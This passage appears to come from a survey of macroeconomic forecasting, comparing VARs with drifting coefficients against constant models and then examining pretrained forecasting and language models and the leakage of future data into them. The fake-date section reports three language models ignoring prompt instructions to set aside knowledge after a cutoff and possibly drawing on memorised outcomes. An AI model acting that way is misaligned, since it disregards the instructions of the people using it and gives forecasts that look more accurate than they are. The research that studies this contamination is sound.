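D'Agostino and colleagues let all 21 coefficients of their three-variable VAR drift, along with the sizes of the shocks and the correlations between them. They use the first 32 quarters of data to set the starting values. They compare the model with constant-coefficient autoregressions and VARs, estimated either on expanding samples or on the latest ten years, and with a separate autoregression for each variable with drifting coefficients and volatilities. The naive benchmark is the four-quarter average for inflation and the no-change forecast for unemployment and the Treasury bill rate. They evaluate the forecasts against figures published about two quarters later.

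The table shows MSFEs relative to the naive forecast for 1970–2007. The constant-coefficient models in it use expanding samples.

| | Naive MSFE | Constant autoregression | Constant VAR | Drifting autoregression | Drifting VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one quarter | 2.15 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 0.86 |
| Inflation, one year | 2.24 | 1.17 | 1.37 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Inflation, two years | 3.06 | 1.19 | 1.60 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
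| Inflation, three years | 3.31 | 1.28 | 1.93 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Unemployment, one quarter | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Unemployment, one year | 1.07 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Unemployment, two years | 2.39 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Unemployment, three years | 3.22 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Treasury bill, one quarter | 0.87 | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Treasury bill, one year | 3.46 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
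| Treasury bill, two years | 7.54 | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Treasury bill, three years | 10.28 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The drifting VAR had the best inflation forecasts at every horizon and the best Treasury bill forecasts, though by smaller margins. The constant VAR forecast unemployment better, and by a wide margin at two and three years.

The constant-parameter VAR's inflation forecasts got worse relative to the benchmark as the horizon grew, because long-horizon forecasts depend mostly on the mean that the coefficients imply. When mean inflation falls, a model that keeps the old mean therefore makes its largest errors at long horizons. A model with a drifting intercept can move to the new mean, while the mean implied by a constant-parameter model estimated on data since 1948 still partly reflects the old one.

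At every horizon, the ten-year rolling windows improved the constant models' inflation forecasts and worsened their forecasts of the other two variables. At the three-year horizon, the VAR's ratio fell from 1.93 to 1.60 for inflation and rose from 0.47 to 0.85 for unemployment.

These figures come from the 2009 working paper, which reports no significance tests or density scores. Ashley's simulations suggest that with about 160 forecasts, the smallest significant gain is between 14 and 29 percent, depending on how the errors are correlated. The 38 percent gain for inflation at one year exceeds that range. The gains of 14 percent at one quarter and 28 percent at three years are borderline, and the three-year gain rests on only about 12 separate periods. The journal version, D'Agostino, Gambetti and Giannone (2013), also finds the drifting model's inflation forecasts much more accurate than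 any competing model's, including after the mid-1980s.

The next table shows the results for 1985–2007. The working paper's main table for these years contains errors. It lists the naive forecast's one-quarter MSFE for inflation as 20.93, while two later tables list it as 0.93, and some of its ratios for the constant autoregression are several times larger than those in the later tables. The autoregression's figures below therefore come from the later tables.

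| | Naive MSFE | Constant autoregression | Constant VAR | Drifting autoregression | Drifting VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year | 0.45 | 1.20 | 2.22 | 1.16 | 0.91 |
| Inflation, three years | 0.92 | 0.92 | 3.47 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Unemployment, one year | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Unemployment, three years | 2.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Treasury bill, one year | 2.09 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
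| Treasury bill, three years | 7.69 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

For inflation over the next year, the drifting VAR's MSFE advantage over the naive forecast shrank from 38 to 9 percent. This is the loss of predictability that other researchers found after the mid-1980s. At three years, the advantage grew from 28 to 48 percent. The drifting VAR's MSFE rose only from 0.41 at one year to 0.48 at three years, while the naive forecast's MSFE doubled. A model with a roughly correct estimate of where inflation will settle has this advantage when the trend is stable. However, the three-year comparison rests on the 92 quarters from 1985 to 2007, which contain fewer than eight separate three-year periods.

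### Explosive draws and the size of the drift

Some of the coefficient sets that D'Agostino and colleagues draw from the posterior are explosive, meaning that a deviation from the mean grows over time instead of dying out. If an interest rate is 5 percentage points above its mean and 97 percent of the deviation survives each quarter, the rate is still 3.5 points above the mean after three years. If 103 percent of the deviation carries over each quarter, the rate is 7.1 points above the mean after three years.

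D'Agostino and colleagues discarded the explosive draws in their main results, then repeated the exercise with them included. In a third run they discarded them again but cut the prior variance of the quarterly steps to a tenth, so the coefficients and volatilities drifted less. The table shows the drifting VAR's relative MSFE in the three runs for 1970–2007.

| | Main setting | Less drift | Explosive draws kept |
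|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Inflation, three years | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Unemployment, one year | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Unemployment, three years | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Treasury bill, one year | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Treasury bill, three years | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.21 |

Keeping the explosive draws reduced accuracy most at three years, where the Treasury bill forecast went from 16 percent better than the naive one to 21 percent worse. The two sets of forecasts differ most before the mid-1980s, when inflation and interest rates were very persistent, so the posterior contained more explosive draws. Keeping the draws also reduced accuracy later, raising the three-year ratio for the Treasury bill from 0.61 to 0.88 for 1985–2007.

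Discarding the draws amounts to a prior belief that the series always return to some mean, even if the mean moves. That belief is reasonable for inflation and interest rates, and the results support it. Because this restriction may also have improved the forecasts, a reader cannot attribute the model's success to drifting coefficients alone.

D'Agostino and colleagues describe the results with less drift as comparable to the main ones, and averaged over the three variables they are almost identical. But less drift made the inflation forecasts worse and the unemployment forecasts better, so that at three years the drifting VAR nearly matched the constant one for unemployment. Using one setting for all coefficients is therefore a compromise between inflation and unemployment forecasts. The main setting comes from Giorgio Primiceri's 2005 study of postwar US data, which was not available to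 forecasters in the 1970s.

The choice of prior affects whether a model detects parameter change, as well as how well it forecasts when parameters change. Aastveit and colleagues used data from 1961 to 2007 to calculate the probability that the coefficients of a four-variable VAR changed in 1984. The probability was 91 percent with the prior that best fitted the data, but 6 percent with a common fixed prior.

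### Whether other variables help to forecast inflation

D'Agostino and colleagues found that unemployment and the interest rate helped to forecast inflation only if the coefficients drifted. The VAR did worse than the autoregression when its coefficients were constant, but much better when they drifted. The researchers interpret this to mean that the short-run links between the variables contain useful information once the model allows for changes in the trends.

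Clark and Ravazzolo (2012), in *The Macroeconomic Forecasting Performance of Autoregressive Models*, reached a different conclusion in a similar test. They forecast the same three variables plus GDP growth in real time from 1985 to mid-2011, re-estimating on expanding samples that begin in 1955. The table shows RMSEs, calculated from their results, relative to an autoregression with constant coefficients and volatility. As in Clark's earlier study, the one-quarter forecast is for the quarter in progress.

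| | Autoregression, stochastic volatility | Autoregression, drift and stochastic volatility | VAR, constant | VAR, stochastic volatility | VAR, drift and stochastic volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one quarter | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| Inflation, eight quarters | 0.91 | 0.83 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Unemployment, one quarter | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Unemployment, eight quarters | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.19 |
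| Treasury bill, one quarter | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Treasury bill, eight quarters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.19 |

Drifting coefficients again improved inflation forecasts two years ahead, and the best model was an autoregression with drifting coefficients, whose RMSE was 17 percent below that of the same model with constant coefficients. Adding the other variables raised the error. This contradicts D'Agostino and colleagues, who found the drifting VAR much more accurate than the drifting autoregression both before and after 1985.

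The sample period does not explain the disagreement, because Clark and Ravazzolo find the same ranking for 1985–2007. The size of the models and the priors probably explain more of it. Clark and Ravazzolo's VAR has four variables and four lags, so it has 68 drifting coefficients, more than three times as many as D'Agostino and colleagues' model. Their prior for the coefficients' quarterly changes is also much looser. It centres on a standard deviation of about 0.19 and has the weight of one observation, while D'Agostino and colleagues' prior keeps the changes to about 1 percent of the initial uncertainty and has the weight of 32. With loose priors on many coefficients, noise in the data can appear as changes in the coefficients. The target also differs, since Clark and Ravazzolo forecast inflation in a single quarter, which is noisier than a two-year average.

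Aastveit and colleagues found that a drifting VAR with a tight prior and only two lags was the best or close to the best model for real-time forecasts of output growth, unemployment and the federal funds rate from 1996 to 2013. It was not the best for inflation, where most ways of allowing for change gave modest gains over a VAR estimated on all data since 1961. Mean inflation had finished falling by 1996, so a drifting mean had less change to capture than in a test that begins in 1970 or 1985.

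Studies repeatedly find that inflation models forecast better when their long-run mean can drift, especially at horizons of a year or more. Whether adding unemployment and interest rates helps depends on how tightly the researcher limits the drift.

### Unemployment and the break of 2008

Unemployment forecasts gain more from including other variables than from letting parameters drift. Over D'Agostino and colleagues' full evaluation period, the two-year-ahead MSFE of the constant-parameter VAR was less than half that of the constant-parameter autoregression. This is probably because interest rates and inflation tend to rise before a downturn, so a VAR can predict increases in unemployment that past unemployment alone does not signal.

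However, combining the figures for the two windows shows that about nine-tenths of the VAR's total lead in squared error at two years came from before 1985, a period with four recessions. For 1985–2007, the VAR's two-year ratio was 0.42 and the autoregression's was 0.53, and the autoregression did better at one year.

Clark and Ravazzolo found that over 1985–2007 their constant VAR's eight-quarter RMSE for unemployment was 18 percent below the constant autoregression's. But when they extended the test by 14 quarters, to mid-2011, it was 11 percent above. The VAR's forecasts worsened more in the crisis because they relied on relationships that then changed. This is consistent with Aastveit and colleagues' finding that the link between output and unemployment broke in 2008.

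A drifting VAR adapts slowly to such a break because its prior allows only small changes in the coefficients from one period to the next. Aastveit and colleagues found clear shifts in the coefficients of their drifting VAR beginning in the early or mid-1980s, but little change around 2007. They found larger movements after the recession when they used a 20-year rolling window. They note that coefficients at the end of a sample are always hard to estimate precisely, and that smoothing the whole path of coefficients hides recent changes. In Clark and Ravazzolo's test, the drifting VAR forecast unemployment worse than any other model in the table at both horizons.

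### Forecasting the recovery

Aastveit and colleagues' real-time test on the recovery also covered models with drifting coefficients. In the 2015 version of their paper, the test runs from the third quarter of 2009 to the end of 2013. Their benchmark is a four-variable VAR with constant coefficients, estimated on all data since 1961. They made each forecast in two ways, one using only the model and data up to the previous quarter, and the other starting from the Survey of Professional Forecasters' estimate of the current quarter and using the model for later quarters. From 2009 on, all forecasts assume a federal funds rate of 0.15 percent, because the models would otherwise sometimes have predicted very negative rates.

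The table shows RMSEs four quarters ahead, relative to the benchmark without the survey. Inflation is the four-quarter rate for core consumption prices.

| Estimation method | Unemployment, model only | Unemployment, survey start | Core inflation, model only | Core inflation, survey start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding from 1961 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Expanding from 1985 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
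| 20-year rolling window | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Average over several windows | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The drifting model reduced the error for both variables by 16 to 18 percent, but estimating the VAR on data from 1985 onward did almost as well. Compared with that VAR, the drifting model showed no gain for unemployment and a 3 percent gain for inflation. Most of the drifting model's gain apparently came from giving less weight to the data before the mid-1980s, and drift was one of several ways to do that.

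Better information about the current quarter improved accuracy more than any of these methods. Starting from survey estimates of the current quarter lowered the 1961 benchmark's error by 26 percent for unemployment and 24 percent for inflation. Comparisons that ignore monthly data therefore leave out a larger source of accuracy than the choice between constant and drifting coefficients.

Aastveit and colleagues ran the same test with a 13-variable VAR. Drawing paths for so many coefficients would take too long, so for the drifting version they used a shortcut by Gary Koop and Dimitris Korobilis. It shrinks the weight on each past quarter by 1 percent for every quarter that passes, so a quarter from 20 years ago counts 45 percent as much as the latest one. With constant coefficients, the large VAR's four-quarter RMSE for unemployment was 1.23 points, compared with 1.26 for the small drifting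 VAR. For core inflation it was 0.79, compared with 0.55. Adding variables thus worked about as well as adding drift for unemployment, but much worse for inflation.

Letting the parameters drift did little to improve the large model's forecasts. Its error four quarters ahead was unchanged for unemployment and 8 percent lower for inflation, but its inflation error one quarter ahead rose by 28 percent. Aastveit and colleagues had only 18 forecast errors, so they did not test any of these differences for significance, and they concluded that no method was clearly the best.

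### Interest rates

Clark and Ravazzolo found that parameter drift improved forecasts of the short-term interest rate most at short horizons. It cut the one-quarter-ahead RMSE by about 20 percent in both the autoregression and the VAR. Eight quarters ahead, it did not improve the autoregression and raised the VAR's RMSE by 32 percent. D'Agostino and colleagues, by contrast, found that the VAR with drifting parameters beat the naive forecast at every horizon and did best at three years.

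Explosive draws probably explain the difference. Clark and Ravazzolo do not list discarding them among their estimation steps, and their results show a pattern similar to the one D'Agostino and colleagues got when they kept the draws. Clark and Ravazzolo also let the coefficients keep drifting during the forecast period, which gives an initially stable model more chances to become explosive.

Both studies agree that the rate's own past contains most of what the models can use. D'Agostino and colleagues' drifting autoregression was nearly as accurate as the drifting VAR, with ratios of 0.63 and 0.61 at three years in 1985–2007. A simpler model also did well in Clark and Ravazzolo's test. They kept the autoregression's coefficients constant but let the variance of the shocks depend on recent shocks:

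$$h_t = a_0 + a_1 v_{t-1}^2 + a_2 h_{t-1},$$

where $v$ is the shock and $h$ its variance. This is a GARCH model, a type common in finance. Its RMSE was 17 percent below the constant autoregression's at one quarter and 8 percent below at eight, so some of the gain from drift at short horizons may come from giving the volatile early 1980s less weight in estimation.

Neither study includes the rise in interest rates that began in 2022. D'Agostino and colleagues' window ends in 2007, and Clark and Ravazzolo's includes ten quarters when the rate was near zero and a forecast of no change was enough.

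### Density forecasts

Allowing the size of shocks to change has improved density forecasts more reliably than letting the coefficients drift. Clark had already found that changing shock sizes improved real-time forecast intervals up to 2008. The table shows how much stochastic volatility improved the forecasts from Clark and Ravazzolo's VAR with constant coefficients. A positive difference in log score or a CRPS ratio below 1 means an improvement on the VAR with constant volatility. Clark and Ravazzolo calculated the log scores with the normal approximation.

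| | Log score difference, 1985–2007 | Log score difference, 1985–2011 | CRPS ratio, 1985–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one quarter | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Inflation, eight quarters | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| Unemployment, one quarter | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Unemployment, eight quarters | −0.07 | −0.71 | 1.00 |
| Treasury bill, one quarter | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Treasury bill, eight quarters | −0.26 | −0.40 | 1.06 |

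Stochastic volatility improved the one-quarter densities of all three variables by both scores, and the gain remained when the window included the crisis. It did not help two years ahead for unemployment or the Treasury bill rate.

The large loss for unemployment comes almost entirely from the crisis. A difference of −0.71 over about 99 forecasts adds up to −70 log points, of which only about 6 had accumulated by the end of 2007. After two calm decades, the stochastic volatility model's estimates implied small shocks, so it gave very little probability to the rise in unemployment that followed. The constant-volatility model had wider densities because its estimates still reflected the 1970s. One quarter ahead, Clark and Ravazzolo found that the stochastic volatility model fell behind for only a few quarters, until its volatility estimates had risen. Two years ahead, it took longer to recover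 because it had made the forecasts before the crisis. The CRPS, which gives extreme quarters less weight, is the same for both models.

When Clark and Ravazzolo made volatility return towards an average level, with 90 percent of any deviation remaining after each quarter, the eight-quarter loss for unemployment shrank from −0.71 to −0.12, but the gain for inflation at that horizon also shrank, from 0.14 to 0.04. Fat-tailed shocks and GARCH did not consistently improve the forecasts, although GARCH in an autoregression gave better one-quarter densities for the Treasury bill rate than stochastic volatility did. In the version published in 2015, Clark and Ravazzolo use only the US data and again find that ordinary stochastic volatility is the best choice overall.

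Adding drifting coefficients to an autoregression with stochastic volatility slightly improved its inflation densities but made its unemployment densities much worse. The CRPS for unemployment was 34 to 49 percent higher than the constant autoregression's, even though the point forecasts were nearly as good. The model probably overstated the uncertainty about the coefficients. When unemployment is 6 percent, a change of 0.03 in the coefficient on last quarter's rate moves the forecast by 0.18 points, almost as much as the autoregression's typical one-quarter error of 0.22.

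Overly wide densities can also score well by accident. Over 1985–2011, a VAR with drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility had an average eight-quarter log score for unemployment 0.87 better than a VAR with stochastic volatility alone, but its CRPS was 18 percent worse. Over 1985–2007, its log score was also worse, by 0.47. Wide densities got better log scores during the crisis, regardless of why they were wide.

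According to Clark and Ravazzolo, the journal version of D'Agostino and colleagues' study finds that combining drifting coefficients with stochastic volatility improves both point and density forecasts. Aastveit and colleagues' CRPS results for the recovery also resemble their point forecast results. Both teams use priors that tightly limit the drift, which may again explain why their drifting models did better than Clark and Ravazzolo's.

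### Newer models

Recent work tries to keep the benefits of parameter drift while limiting the noise it adds. The factor model of Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues does this by estimating only a few paths from the data instead of dozens, and it gave sharper intervals for output growth than a standard drifting VAR.

*Real-Time Forecasting Using Mixed-Frequency VARs With Time-Varying Parameters* (2025) combines monthly and quarterly data in one VAR with drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility, and estimates the unpublished monthly values of the quarterly series. The comparison covers US GDP, industrial production, consumer prices and unemployment, and includes versions without drift and without monthly data to separate the two effects. On average the full model beat its competitors in real time, with the clearest gains for inflation and unemployment. The inflation gain agrees with older evidence.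 For unemployment, where drift had often failed to help, part of the gain may come from the monthly data.

Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011), in *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series*, compared many ways of modelling breaks and found that none was consistently the best. The studies of the three US series suggest one reason: a prior that suits inflation, whose mean has moved a great deal, allows too much drift for unemployment.

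## Pretrained models that may have seen the outcomes

A pretrained model starts from what it learned from other data, whereas a Bayesian VAR starts from a prior that the researcher writes down. Developers of a time series foundation model train a neural network on a very large number of series, on subjects such as energy, traffic and weather, to predict the later part of each series from the earlier part. They then freeze its parameters. A user supplies the history of a new series and gets a forecast without estimating anything. This is called zero-shot forecasting. Guerron (2026), in *Chronos-2*, contrasts it with the older practice of fitting a separate model to every series. Amazon's Chronos-2 model has 120 million parameters, far more than anyone could estimate from quarterly US data. Researchers can also forecast with general language models by writing the latest figures into a prompt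 and asking for inflation a year ahead.

Most foundation models use a mechanism called attention, which calculates new weights on past observations for each input even though the model's parameters are fixed. As Chen and Wang point out, the same network can therefore weight the past differently after a recent spell of high inflation than after a calm one. In a VAR, by contrast, last quarter's inflation has the same coefficient in every forecast until the researcher estimates the model again.

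Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing BISTRO*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), write out the difference between the two approaches. In slightly changed notation, it is

$$\text{VAR: } \hat y_{t+h|t} = f\big(Y_t;\,\hat\theta(Y_t)\big), \qquad \text{pretrained model: } \hat y_{t+h|t} = g\big(Y_t;\,\hat W(Z)\big).$$

$Y_t$ is the data up to the forecast origin, and $Z$ is the data on which the developers trained the network. The VAR's coefficients $\hat\theta$ depend only on $Y_t$, so ending the sample at the origin keeps later data out of the estimates. The pretrained parameters $\hat W$ depend on $Z$, which the researcher doesn't cut off at the origin. If someone tests a model released in 2025 on forecasts from 2008, $Y_t$ ends in 2008 but $Z$ may run to 2024, so the evaluation window may not be out of sample for the pretrained model.

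### Two kinds of leakage

Carriero and colleagues distinguish two ways later information can enter a pretrained model. Temporal contamination means the training data contain the outcomes the model is later asked to forecast. Revision leakage means they contain revisions that statistical agencies published after the forecast origin. For a forecast made in May 2022, a developer could stop the training data at the first quarter of 2022 but use today's figures for the earlier quarters. The model would not have seen later outcomes, but it would have learned from revisions published after May 2022.

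Revisions to GDP growth average more than one percentage point at an annual rate, so revision leakage could matter a good deal for output. Temporal contamination is the main danger for inflation, unemployment and interest rates, which are revised little or not at all after publication.

Economic data are a tiny part of most training collections, but a model could easily still have seen the outcomes it is asked to forecast. According to Koyuncu and colleagues, economic and financial series make up roughly 0.1 percent of the 27 billion observations used to train MOIRAI, a model from Salesforce. That is about 27 million observations, compared with about 100,000 in the whole FRED-MD panel of monthly US series. How much this exposure improves a model's forecasts is harder to determine. A time series model typically receives numbers without names or dates, so it would have to recognise a series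 from its shape, whereas a language model gets the date in the prompt and has been trained on many articles about what happened next.

### Fake dates

Researchers who test language models on past data often tell the models to ignore anything after the forecast date. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024) did this and reported lower errors for inflation than the Survey of Professional Forecasters at most horizons, but their model had been trained on text from the years it was forecasting. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) presents a way to check whether such an instruction works.

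Their first test compares two prompts. One gives the date as 15 May 2005, reports an interest rate of 3.0 percent, GDP growth of 3.6 percent and inflation of 3.5 percent, and asks for the Federal Reserve's rate a year later. It forbids the model from using any other knowledge from after 15 May 2002. The other prompt has the same figures and cutoff but gives the date as 15 February 2030. If the model follows the cutoff, it can use only the three figures and its older knowledge in both cases, so the answers should have the same distribution.

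The second test moves the cutoff to the forecast date, as researchers do in practice. A difference in this test could also come from what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. For 2005, the model has been trained on speeches, policy reports and commentary that a prompt with three numbers leaves out, but it has no such material for dates well after its release. Its forecasts for past dates may therefore be more accurate than its future forecasts will be, even if it never uses an outcome.

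Eliseev and Seleznev ran both tests on three open-weight models from 2025, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. For each of 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025, they drew 100 answers to each prompt for the interest rate, consumer price inflation and GDP growth one year ahead. All three models failed both tests for all three variables, even after a strict correction for the number of dates. The answers differed most around the 2007–2009 crisis and the pandemic.

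Including the true date in the prompt can change a model's forecasts in different ways even when the economic figures are similar. In November 2008 inflation was 3.7 percent, growth 0.8 percent and the interest rate 1 percent. In May 2021 they were 4.2, 0.4 and 0 percent. With the true 2008 date, the models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates than with a fake date, because they treated the figures as the start of a recession. With the true 2021 date, they forecast higher growth, because they treated the economy as recovering from the pandemic.

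A forecaster in November 2008 also knew that a recession was under way, so these examples show that the models ignored the cutoff, but not that they used later information. There is less direct evidence that they did. In an inflation forecast dated August 2008, Qwen3's explanation referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. Few of the explanations that Eliseev and Seleznev read by hand contained such a clear reference to later events, but an explanation without one is only weak evidence that the model did not use later information. Asked for the Federal Reserve's rate in May 2006, Kimi-K2 answered 5.0 percent and justified it by the Federal Reserve's behaviour in the 1990s. The Federal Reserve did raise its rate to 5.0 percent that month, and the explanation does not show whether the answer came from reasoning or from memorised data.

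The tests could mislead because a model might respond to the date itself. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev set the cutoff near the models' release and varied the fake date up to 2035. The answers changed somewhat, and Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month in the prompt, but in most cases the changes were much smaller than the gap between answers for real and fake dates. A model that has seen the outcomes could also pass the tests, because leaked information could affect both sets of answers equally.

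### Measuring what a model has memorised

*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) examines how much memorised outcomes improve a forecast, using 429 statements and minutes from the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee between 2000 and 2026. Its control is ChronoGPT, a family of small language models with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text from before the end of that year. For the 2008 documents, for example, it uses the version whose training text ends in 2007, which can't have memorised the outcomes.

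Arunkumar and colleagues first gave each model only a quarter's date and asked whether GDP growth, as first reported, was above 2 percent. They measured the answers by the AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one. A model that hasn't seen the outcomes can still score above 0.5, the value expected from pure guessing, because some answers happen to line up with eras of strong or weak growth. For example, a ChronoGPT version trained on text up to 2011 scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 on. They therefore compare each model with the dated ChronoGPT versions instead of with 0.5.

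They then used the models' readings of each document to forecast current-quarter GDP growth. The forecasting equation combined a summary of eleven monthly indicators, in the vintages available at the time, with five scores from the latest document, such as how tight policy was and how large the risk of inflation was. The test covered 150 monthly origins from 2012 to 2024. The table gives results for some of the models. The premium is the percentage by which a model's readings lowered the RMSE compared with those of the correctly dated ChronoGPT.

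| Model | AUC, date only | Premium for GDP | Premium when leaving out one year at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, dated to each document | 0.48 | – | – |
| ChronoGPT, text to 2011 | 0.64 | 0.6% | −4.1 to 4.9% |
| ChronoGPT, text to 2024 | 0.64 | 3.4% | −0.9 to 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.66 | 1.4% | −2.4 to 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.79 | 3.4% | −0.3 to 6.3% |
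| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.83 | 2.4% | −1.2 to 4.4% |

Six of the seven modern models did significantly better on the probe than the dated control, which is good evidence that they had memorised which years had strong growth. But the forecasts barely improved, and none of the premiums was significant. The model with the best AUC did not have the largest premium. For consumer price inflation, the premiums ranged from −4.2 to 0.9 percent.

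These results do not show that leakage is harmless, because the test could reliably detect only a premium of 8.8 to 13.1 percent. If the true premium is 3.4 percent, detecting it would take very roughly 85 to 185 years of quarterly data instead of 12.5. The GDP equation was also no more accurate than the average of past growth rates, so it is poorly suited to detecting small improvements. Memorised outcomes could affect the forecast only through five scores in a regression, whereas they can affect it much more directly when a researcher asks a language model for next year's inflation.

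Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that an audit should test directly whether a model has memorized the outcomes, by comparing it with models that cannot have seen them. Forecast accuracy alone is too crude a test.

### Keeping the outcomes out

The simplest remedy is to score only forecasts made after the model's release. Eliseev and Seleznev prefer the release date to the developer's stated training cutoff because stated cutoffs are often vague. Arunkumar and colleagues found no Federal Reserve document dated after November 2022 in the training text of OLMo-2, which anyone can search, although the model's stated cutoff is a year later.

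Scoring a model only on outcomes from after its release ensures that it has not seen them, but leaves very little data. Chronos-2 came out in October 2025. By early December 2026, nobody could score even one of its year-ahead quarterly forecasts, because the fourth quarter had not ended. At one forecast a quarter, collecting the 100 needed according to Ashley's simulations would take 25 years, and the model will be long obsolete by then.

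A second remedy is to train language models on dated text. ChronoGPT and DatedGPT are two families of such models, and the latter has twelve versions whose training text ends in successive years from 2013 to 2024. DatedGPT versions trained on text from the outcome period predicted asset returns better than versions without it, so leakage can be large enough to measure where data are plentiful. Both families have only 1.3 to 1.55 billion parameters, orders of magnitude fewer than leading language models. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well a leading model would have forecast in 2010.

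A third approach is to train on artificial data. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) trains a neural network on both actual data and data simulated from a structural model, because a few hundred quarters of history are too few to train this type of network. The simulated data are free of future information only if the researcher also estimates the structural model on past data alone.

### How MACROCAST works

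MACROCAST, which Carriero and colleagues published in June 2026, takes the third approach furthest. It has about one million parameters and replaces attention with a recurrent network, which reads the data month by month and updates a running summary of the past:

$$H_t = A(x_t)\,H_{t-1} + B(x_t)\,x_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the new data and $H_t$ is the summary the network uses to produce its forecasts. The matrices $A$ and $B$ depend on $x_t$, so an unusual month can change how much of the old summary the network keeps.

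Carriero and colleagues train it in two stages:

1. They generate about ten million artificial series from seven families of formulas, including trends with seasons, sudden steps, isolated spikes and processes that return to a mean. The network learns to forecast the end of each series from its beginning. This takes about 28 hours on one graphics processor and uses no real data.
2. For each month's vintage of FRED-MD, they estimate factor models, Bayesian VARs and simple autoregressions on that vintage alone, and simulate 400-month histories from them. They add histories made by joining random blocks of the vintage's own data. The 2,100 simulated panels then adapt the network to macroeconomic data.

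The second stage takes under 45 minutes per vintage, including nine minutes to train the network, so repeating it for the roughly 300 vintages from August 1999 to December 2024 takes less than ten days. Repeating this stage every month for a model with hundreds of millions of parameters would be impractical for most institutions.

The procedure keeps both kinds of leakage out of the data, but its designers still had hindsight, as in any real-time simulation. They knew about 2008 and 2020 when they chose to include sudden steps and spikes in the artificial series.

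### What it achieved

MACROCAST had a lower RMSE than the benchmark, an autoregression with one lag, for about 80 percent of the combinations of series and horizon, but the gains were small. Its median RMSE ratio to the benchmark across 123 series was 0.971 one month ahead and 0.995 a year ahead, compared with 0.977 and 0.996 for Chronos-2. The table gives the ratios for unemployment and the federal funds rate, excluding the first half of 2020.

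| RMSE relative to the autoregression | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment: Bayesian VAR | 0.814 | 0.969 | 1.002 | 1.046 |
| Unemployment: Chronos-2 | 0.811 | 0.974 | 1.007 | 0.991 |
| Unemployment: MACROCAST | 0.958 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 1.001 |
| Federal funds rate: Bayesian VAR | 1.557 | 1.258 | 1.098 | 1.126 |
| Federal funds rate: Chronos-2 | 0.874 | 0.924 | 0.939 | 1.009 |
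| Federal funds rate: MACROCAST | 0.863 | 0.893 | 0.952 | 0.989 |

For inflation, Carriero and colleagues report only the median ratio for a group of 18 series, mostly price indexes. MACROCAST's median was 0.962 at one month, slightly worse than Chronos-2's 0.953, and about 0.998 at longer horizons.

These ratios are not comparable with those for the drifting VARs, because the targets differ. The models forecast the monthly change in unemployment and in the funds rate, and for price indexes the change in the monthly inflation rate. The month-to-month change in unemployment a year from now is nearly unpredictable, so we should expect ratios near 1. A central bank instead wants to know the level of unemployment or the average rate of inflation. The Bayesian VAR's very poor results for the funds rate also reflect this choice of targets. Carriero and colleagues warn that, because the VAR was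 estimated on changes, its results do not contradict earlier, more favourable findings. A VAR estimated on levels might have been a much stronger rival.

Chronos-2 was far better than MACROCAST at forecasting unemployment one month ahead. Contamination could explain the gain, but the Bayesian VAR did equally well with no access to later data, so a gain of that size is possible without contamination.

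MACROCAST's advantage also varied over time. For the funds rate, its good ratio over the whole period is due to a large advantage during the rate cuts of 2008–2009. When rates rose in 2022–2023, the simple autoregression forecast considerably better. MACROCAST also trailed for unemployment in 2022–2024.

### Chronos-2 and BISTRO on macroeconomic data

Pablo Guerron-Quintana, Sumit Kumar and Zhe Liang, in a working paper of May 2026, compare Chronos-2 with Bayesian VARs on small, medium and large sets of FRED-MD variables. According to Carriero and colleagues' account of the paper, Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, and its lead was largest in crises. Extra training on a short macroeconomic sample made its forecasts less accurate for most variables and horizons, apparently because it overfitted. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024), which compares several foundation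 models, also found little benefit from such training.

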